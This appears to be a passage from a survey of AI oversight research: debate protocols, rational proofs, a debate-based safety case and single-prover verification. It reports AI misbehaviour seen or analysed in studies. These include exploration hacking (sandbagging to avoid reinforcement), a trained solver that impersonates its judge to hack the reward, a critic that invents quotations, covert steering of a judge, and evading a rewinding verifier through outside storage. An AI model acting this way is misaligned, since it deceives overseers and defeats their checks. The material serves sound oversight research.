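In Kraak and colleagues' experiment, the small model could not tell flawed programs from sound ones even without an opponent. When it checked them alone, it flagged 24 of the 34 flawed programs but also 28 of the 39 sound ones, about seven in ten of each. Kraak and colleagues conclude from the 24 it caught that debate can help a strong deceiver. But a debater that cannot tell whether a program is flawed has no sound argument to offer, and the judge in this experiment could not tell either. To test whether skill at arguing is enough to beat the true answer, an experimenter would have to show the small model where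 the flaw is and see whether it still loses.

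## Can a reward for winning take the place of honesty?

The guarantees so far assume that at least one prover plays the honest role. This assumption may be unnecessary if the honest role earns the highest reward, because a prover that cares only about its reward would then play it. Canetti and colleagues observe that protocols designed for one honest prover often seem to work when both provers are selfish and want opposite outcomes. As evidence, they point to real systems that use refereed delegation and make it profitable to report the truth.

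### Paying for the right answer

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) develops this idea for a single prover that is neither honest nor malicious. The prover sends an answer, and the verifier pays it an amount that depends on the answer and some coin tosses. The prover wants the highest average payment, so the verifier has to set the payments so that the true answer earns more on average than any other.

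Azar and Micali do this with a strictly proper scoring rule, a way of rewarding forecasts under which only the true probabilities earn the highest average score. The verifier uses this rule to learn how many assignments satisfy a formula.

1. The prover states a count. Dividing it by the number of possible assignments gives q, the claimed chance that a random assignment satisfies the formula.
2. The verifier picks one assignment at random and checks it.
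3. It pays 4q − 2q² if the assignment satisfies the formula, and 2 − 2q² if it does not.

The three-variable formula that the decider solved earlier has eight possible assignments, and only "x false, y true, z false" satisfies it.

| Count the prover states | Payment if the random assignment satisfies the formula | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 1.750 |
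| 1 (true) | 0.469 | 1.969 | 1.781 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.875 | 1.750 |
| 4 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |

The verifier never finds out whether the count was right. In sum-check, the prover has to defend its count with further values, such as the −6 in the earlier example, but here it only has to state a number. The payment therefore removes the need for the prover to be sincere or to defend its count. The prover still has to find the count, since Azar and Micali say that correctness depends on its computing power as well as its self-interest. A prover that can't count the assignments will send its best guess, and Azar and Micali leave open whether a verifier could tell it from one that knows the answer.

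The payment may also be too small to motivate the search. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023) measures this by a lower bound on the difference in average reward between the best message and the second best. In the table, the difference is about 0.03. With 100 variables, miscounting by one reduces the prover's reward by about 10^−60, so a prover that pays anything for its computing time would do better to estimate the count.

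Suppose the journal editor asks how many of the 600 lines are faulty, checks one line at random and pays in dollars by the same formula. A prover that misses line 412 and answers "none" loses less than a thousandth of a cent on average. Competition between provers doesn't necessarily help. Canetti and colleagues describe a verifier that can't distinguish two models whose error rates differ by less than some threshold. Once a prover's model's error rate is below that threshold, the verifier will choose that model at least half the time, so the prover has no reason to improve it.

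### From a winning strategy to an honest model

Azar and Micali's prover works out which answer earns the largest reward and gives that answer. A trained model may not do this calculation. Training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned rewards, so a developer has to show that training produced the behaviour the rewards were meant to encourage.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the developer would have to prove. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent in a game such as prover-estimator debate. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, which Evans and colleagues would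 call truthfulness.

The argument is a chain, and every link has to hold.

| Link | How it could fail | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The best strategy in the game is to answer correctly | Judges share a bias, or debaters can win with a false claim that nobody can refute | Motive |
| Models of realistic size can play that strategy | Turning a hunch into a step-by-step argument takes too much computing | Ability |
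| Training can find the strategy | Training gets stuck on a worse one | Training process |
| The models try whatever would earn them more | They avoid a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it | Motive |
| The agent keeps playing this way in use | It meets new kinds of question, or behaved well only because it was in training | Training process and motive |
| The errors that remain do little harm | A few errors are enough for sabotage | The setting in which the agent works |

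Buhl and colleagues examine the first link by imagining a procedure, far too long to run, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide every branch. The developer has to show that the game gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and that those answers are mostly true. Judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but their shared biases won't. Some truths, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth trying, may also have no step-by-step defence.

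For the fifth link, the developer keeps holding debates about the agent's answers and actions after it goes into use, and retrains the agent on the results. The last link assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as it can. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, it has about ten chances to do damage, so the argument fails if ten bad actions are enough to sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues therefore keep the agent in an offline data centre, let it work for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then reset everything.

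### Exploration hacking

The fourth link fails if the model engages in exploration hacking, a form of sandbagging in which it avoids behaviour that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce that behaviour. These proposals rely on reinforcement learning, which lets a model try different behaviours and strengthens those that earn high rewards. It cannot strengthen a behaviour the model never tries. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a debater knows a good counterargument but never uses it because it doesn't want humans to learn of it.

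Suppose the editor's prover can spot divisions by zero but never mentions one in its practice debates. Its score rises while it learns to find other kinds of error, then levels off. A prover that had reached the limit of its ability would produce the same pattern of scores. Doubling the reward for a win would not change its behaviour, since it is already giving up rewards on purpose.

Buhl and colleagues want developers to obtain "exploration guarantees", evidence that a model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to hold a debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward the best one earns. Buhl and colleagues think this problem is easier to define than scheming, because the developer only has to ask whether the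 model is passing up reward. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap, and they conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Small training experiments

A few experiments provide evidence about the third link, whether training finds honest play. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate copies of itself about stories the judge could not read. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent during training, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. When they trained a single adviser to persuade the judge, the adviser became more persuasive but the judge did not become more accurate.

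The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, which probably helped the judge more than their rebuttals did. Judges were right after 77 per cent of debates, compared with 75 per cent of sessions where two advisers argued without seeing each other's arguments. But Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so the model earned the same reward for winning with a false answer as with a true one. The experiment supports debate as a way to inform a judge but doesn't show that the reward makes a debater choose the truth.

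Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate more directly. They trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as Alice and one as Bob, for up to 100 rounds on questions about long stories. They updated Bob every round, using larger models' verdicts on whether each subclaim was true, and updated Alice every fifth round. Bob's accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent with no clear upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she behaved almost the same as the untrained model. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

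Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives are structurally mismatched with what this kind of training can teach, but their evidence shows only that these models lacked the ability to play. Alice received at most 20 updates in 100 rounds and barely changed, so the experiment could not show how the incentives would have shaped her play. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, she split claims into subclaims that had little to do with them, and Bob gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to one half. The debates were also too shallow for obfuscated arguments to arise. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a capable model would learn to play honestly.

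### A larger run at Google DeepMind

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used much more capable models. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

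They also trained Alice without Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern called reward hacking. She learned to impersonate the judge in comments she inserted into her solutions, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments. When she trained with Bob, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

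| Source of Alice's reward | Her highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

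Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the reward could overcome a bad motive. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, sometimes so clumsily that she wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is encouraging evidence for the first and third links. It is much weaker evidence for the fourth, because training can reinforce any right answer Alice occasionally gives, whereas an exploration hacker would avoid giving one. The researchers call the test relatively mild.

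The same reward had the opposite effect on Bob. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, and he learned to nitpick in the same way as a Bob instructed to attack. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though she also began using capital letters and making accusations. Alice's reward favoured correct answers as long as the judge could recognise them, but Bob's also encouraged him to attack correct solutions.

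The main experiments also capped Bob's criticisms at between 50 and 150 words. Without a cap, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and others, in which training made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

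Kenton and colleagues also tested Bob's ability to find the correct verdict separately from his ability to defend it. When they trained him with the correct answers on a fixed set of solutions, he learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. A better reward for Bob would not fully solve this problem.

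### Winning while pursuing another aim

Even if every link in the chain held, the reward would depend only on who won. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has several ways to win and can choose among them for reasons of its own. In their example, Alice is debating whether a bridge is unsafe. She wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so she proves that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that hints at poor maintenance.

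They analyse this with the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states probabilities. Suppose she knows a yes-or-no fact that the verdict doesn't depend on. She estimates each probability properly, then adds a small amount Δ if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. The debate draws each step of the transcript at random from the probabilities she states, so a long transcript gradually reveals the fact. Bob can't object to every small difference, because his own estimates come from random samples and contain errors too.

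As long as the bias Δ stays below 1/(16d), where d is about 150 times the sensitivity K, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the program would answer yes. The information she discloses grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until the transcript has revealed most of what there is to know. Doubling the bias therefore quadruples the rate of disclosure, but a large bias gives Bob grounds to challenge her.

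With K = 1, the safe range ends at a bias of 1/2400. At that bias, Δ² times the number of rounds reaches 1 only after 5.76 million rounds. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this is not an exact threshold, but it suggests that small biases of this kind matter mainly in very long debates.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over a window of recent rounds as well as her latest figure. Averaging cancels most random error but leaves a constant bias in place. For a window of W rounds, they prove that an unbiased Alice with a true claim wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one with a constant bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The check catches no bias in the safe range unless the window is longer than 256 rounds, and longer windows mean more work for the verifier. An Alice whose errors cancelled out within each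 window would also pass.

Whether a biased Alice counts as honest depends on the definition. She is honest in the sense that Buhl and colleagues use, because the verdict is correct. She is dishonest on the behavioural reading, because she departs from the prescribed strategy, and slightly insincere on the psychological reading, because she states probabilities that differ from her own estimates.

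A debater can also pursue another aim without misreporting anything. Suppose the editor's proof has a second error at line 530, written by a different co-author from the one who wrote line 412. The prover can name either line and win. If it always names the first author's mistakes, the editor will come to think that this author is careless and the other is not. Every claim the prover makes is true, it believes them all, and it follows the protocol exactly, so it is honest on every reading. Averaging the errors in its claims would not reveal the bias, because its claims contain no errors. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether a research paper contains untrue claims could miss statements that are true but misleading. They suggest also holding debates about the actions the agent takes while preparing the paper, but expect this to reduce the problem only somewhat.

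## Can a verifier do without a truthful prover?

Developers cannot yet show that training makes a debater honest, so a protocol that stays safe when the prover is dishonest would be valuable. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose several in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate works only if the two models have proper incentives and equal abilities and one of them is truthful. The last condition worries them most, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Their protocols use a single prover that the verifier doesn't have to trust.

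Soundness in an ordinary interactive proof does not depend on a truthful prover. In sum-check, the verifier almost always catches a false count, whatever the prover sends. This protection is hard to keep when the computation relies on human judgement.

### Why ordinary proofs fail with human judgement

Sum-check can't include human judgement because it evaluates a formula at values that stand for no real case. An editor, for example, can't judge whether line 3.7 of a proof follows. Chen and colleagues therefore look for proof systems that relativize, meaning that the systems' guarantees hold whatever answers an oracle gives. The PSPACE theorem for debate relativizes, but the matching theorem for a single prover does not, so researchers who wanted to include human judgement turned to debate.

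Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover system can cover every computation with an oracle. The journal editor's 600-line proof shows the difficulty. Suppose that her verdicts on the lines have no pattern, and that the proof passes only if every line follows from the lines it cites. If all 600 do, an honest prover can convince the verifier. Now suppose that line 412 does not follow. A cheating prover can send exactly what the honest prover would have sent if it did. Unless the verifier asks the editor about line 412, it sees the same messages and verdicts in both cases, so it accepts in both. If it asks her about 60 lines chosen at random, it misses line 412 nine times out of ten.

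A real editor's verdicts follow patterns that a protocol might exploit, but a protocol that relativizes has to work whatever those patterns are.

### Checking a random sample

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only robust computations. A computation is robust at level ε if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. They consider this a natural condition for human judgement, since people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could overturn means little. For a single set of subclaims, robustness at 1 per cent also keeps Li and colleagues' measure of sensitivity below 100.

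The simplest of their protocols for robust computations has four steps.

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle, with its answer. It hashes the record into a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the top value.
2. The prover gives an ordinary proof that it has a record with this top value, and that the computation produces the claimed output when it takes its answers from the record.
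3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, along with the hashes that connect them to the top value.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle itself and accepts if all the answers match.

An ordinary proof is enough in step 2 because the computation now reads its answers from the record instead of consulting anyone. The proof doesn't show that the recorded answers are right, so the verifier needs the sample.

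Suppose the computation is robust at 1 per cent and the claimed output is false. More than 1 per cent of the recorded answers must then be wrong, because with fewer errors the computation would still have given the true output. The prover fixed the record before it knew the sample, so each pick has more than a 1 per cent chance of finding a wrong answer. The chance that s picks all miss is therefore less than 0.99^s, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 picks.

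| Chance that the sample misses every wrong answer | Picks at 10% robustness | Picks at 1% robustness | Picks at 0.1% robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Below 1% | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |
| Below one in a million | 132 | 1,375 | 13,809 |

These numbers don't depend on how long the computation is. If it uses a million human judgements, 459 picks are less than one in two thousand of them, but the verifier saves little if it uses only 600.

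The editor's proof fails the condition anyway, because one bad line changes the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would not help her much, because it protects each line from random mistakes but the conclusion still depends on every line. Suppose 21 people judge each line and always agree. A liar could reverse the verdict by changing only 11 of the 12,600 judgements, or less than 0.1 per cent, all about line 412. Even if the verifier accepted a one in six chance of missing the lie, it would have to check roughly 2,000 judgements, while a single reader could check the whole proof with 600.

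Robustness also depends on the true answers, which the verifier doesn't know. For example, a computation might output yes if more than half of a million judgements are yes. If the true split is 600,000 to 400,000, a liar has to change 100,000 answers to turn the output into no. If it is 505,000 to 495,000, changing 5,000 answers is enough, and a sample of 459 misses them all about 10 per cent of the time. A verifier that wrongly assumed 1 per cent robustness would put that risk below 1 per cent. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, an unstable argument does not help a dishonest Alice, although an honest Alice loses her reward if her argument is unstable.

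The hash in this protocol protects the verifier only from provers that cannot find two records with the same top value. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but in those versions the verifier's running time grows with the number of questions to the oracle.

Another of their protocols does not require robustness, but it works only if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial for the questions and another for the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a single random point. As in sum-check, a false polynomial would almost certainly give a different value there. A standard construction turns any database into such an oracle by defining values between its entries, but nobody knows how to do the same for a person's judgement.

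### Restoring the prover to a saved state

The prover has to commit to its record because it could otherwise use false answers in the proof and then give true ones when the verifier asks about individual entries. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this without a hash. Their method works because whoever controls the machine can save an AI prover's state and restore it later.

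In a rewindable proof, the verifier saves the prover's state just after the prover has computed its record. It asks for one entry, restores the saved state, asks for another, and so on. The prover cannot remember the earlier questions, so each reply depends only on the saved state and the current question. Its possible replies therefore amount to a fixed record, even if it never wrote one down. This makes the prover like the program that Blum and Kannan wanted to check, whose answer to one question doesn't depend on the others. Rewinding also enforces a condition that the single-prover protocols of Czerner and colleagues have to assume.

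Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if the prover has storage that the verifier does not rewind. A model that could write to an outside file, or leave a message with another program, could look up what the verifier had already asked and fit its next reply to that. The saved state must also include the prover's source of random numbers. A customer who reaches a model through another company's servers usually cannot impose these conditions, so the method is better suited to a developer checking its own model.

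If the conditions hold, the guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power. At 1 per cent robustness, one run takes 180 picks and accepts a false claim with a probability of at most one third. Thirteen runs, 2,340 picks in total, reduce that probability to below one in a million. After the verifier has read the circuit once in advance, its running time depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on the robustness, and hardly on the length of the computation.

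Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on the handwritten digits from the first debate experiment. Their oracle is a classifier that takes six inked pixels of an image and outputs whether they look like a given digit. Each circuit queries the oracle on many random views of one image and outputs yes if more than half of the answers are yes. The largest circuits had 2^26 oracle gates, or about 67 million queries. The table gives medians over up to 50 images. Running times for the verifier and the prover are shown as multiples of the time needed to evaluate the circuit directly.

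| Questions in the circuit | Questions the verifier asks | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46.2× | 117× |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.83 milliseconds | 0.39× | 59.2× |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12× | 58.8× |

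The verifier asked a median of about 76 questions whatever the size of the circuit, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false output. It became faster than direct evaluation on circuits where direct evaluation would take about seven million questions. The program looked up the classifier's answers in a table, so each question took almost no time. If the answers came from people or a large model, the verifier would save time on much smaller circuits.

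The number of questions was low because these circuits were very robust, typically at 30 to 32 per cent. Guan and colleagues had selected images on which small circuits were robust at 12.5 per cent or more. At 1 per cent robustness, the same level of safety would take about 2,830 questions.

They also point out that the verifier did not need a prover for this task, because it could have estimated each majority by looking at about as many views itself. A prover becomes useful when the circuit does more with the answers than count them, or uses early answers to choose later questions. The experiment included no such circuits. The prover was an ordinary program, not a trained model, and the protocol does not count the computation needed to save and restore its state. Restoring a large model before every question would add computation that these figures leave out.

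In a separate test on a computation with no oracle, removing the hashes and the extra security they require made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than the one in Flock, a leading conventional proof system.

### What the second debater contributes

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether a prover can convince a verifier without revealing confidential data, such as the structure of a new drug. They prove that for some computations it can't. In their hardest case, the verifier can check a laboratory result only by submitting the molecule for testing, which requires knowing its structure.

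They extend this result to debate by turning a debate into a protocol with one prover. The verifier itself plays Bob's side against Alice, using the honest Bob's strategy, and then applies the judge's rule to the exchange.

- **Completeness** carries over because an honest Alice with a true claim wins against every opponent, including the honest Bob.
- **Soundness** carries over because the honest Bob defeats a false claim whatever Alice does.

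The verifier now has to do Bob's work as well as the judge's, so the reduction covers only debates in which the honest Bob runs in polynomial time, as he does in doubly-efficient debate.

The second debater, Bob, therefore saves the verifier work, but he does not let it check anything that it could not check alone with his resources. In the debate where Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob goes through all 600 lines of the editor's proof. A verifier that took over his part would have to do the same, and would then hardly need Alice. Assuming that one debater is honest means assuming that someone reliable does this work for the verifier.

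The benefit to the verifier of dropping Bob, the second debater, depends on what he has to do. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, he computes the sensitivity of Alice's argument and picks a subclaim at random. If the verifier has enough compute for that calculation, it can play Bob itself, and Alice becomes a single prover that it need not trust. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's right strategy depends on Alice's, so the verifier has no single program to run. If Bob is a trained model, the verifier can run a copy on its own machine, but that doesn't show that the copy plays the honest role.

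Chiesa and colleagues also offer a method that needs neither a second debater nor a robust computation. The oracle's operator digitally signs each answer. The prover collects signed answers for the whole computation and proves that it has a complete set, so the verifier never has to repeat a question. The verifier has to trust the signer, who must also answer every question. A laboratory could sign the results of tests that it runs anyway, but the editor would have to judge and sign all 600 lines, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

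### What the single prover still has to do

When a computation is robust, the verifier doesn't need a truthful prover to protect it from a lying one. But completeness requires a prover that can carry out the computation and prove the result. A prover that can't do this, or doesn't make the effort, leaves the verifier with no answer.

The theorems put no limit on how often the honest prover can consult the oracle. If the oracle is a person and the prover puts every question to her, the protocol saves her no work. A useful prover therefore has to predict her answers, as the debaters do in doubly-efficient debate. Suppose it predicts them with 99.9 per cent accuracy and independent errors, in a long computation that is robust at 1 per cent. Its output is almost certainly right, because the computation tolerates ten times as many errors. But the verifier in Guan and colleagues' protocol rejects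 the claim if even one sampled answer is wrong. If it samples 459 answers, it accepts this prover's true claim only about 63 per cent of the time.

A more lenient rule would help but require more checking. If the verifier sampled 2,000 answers and allowed up to ten mistakes, the same prover would nearly always pass, while a false claim would pass only about 1 per cent of the time. Even then, the prover has to be accurate throughout the computation, because it can't predict which answers the verifier will sample. Self-proving models learn to convince a verifier about problems that already have proof systems. Robust tasks could now be added to their training, but a model would still need this accuracy to succeed.

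Someone also has to write the task as a fixed circuit before the protocol can begin. The circuit specifies which questions go to the oracle, in what order, and how to combine the answers. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. Their protocol could confirm that the report matches the result of applying a written procedure to expert judgements, but not that the procedure includes the right questions. If the experts share a mistaken view, the verifier will accept the mistaken conclusion.

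Letting the prover write the circuit would not solve this. A dishonest prover could choose a procedure because it leads to a particular answer, or choose one that is less robust than it looks. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice may devise the plan, but she has to defend it against Bob. With one prover, the verifier must either judge the plan or get one from a trusted source.
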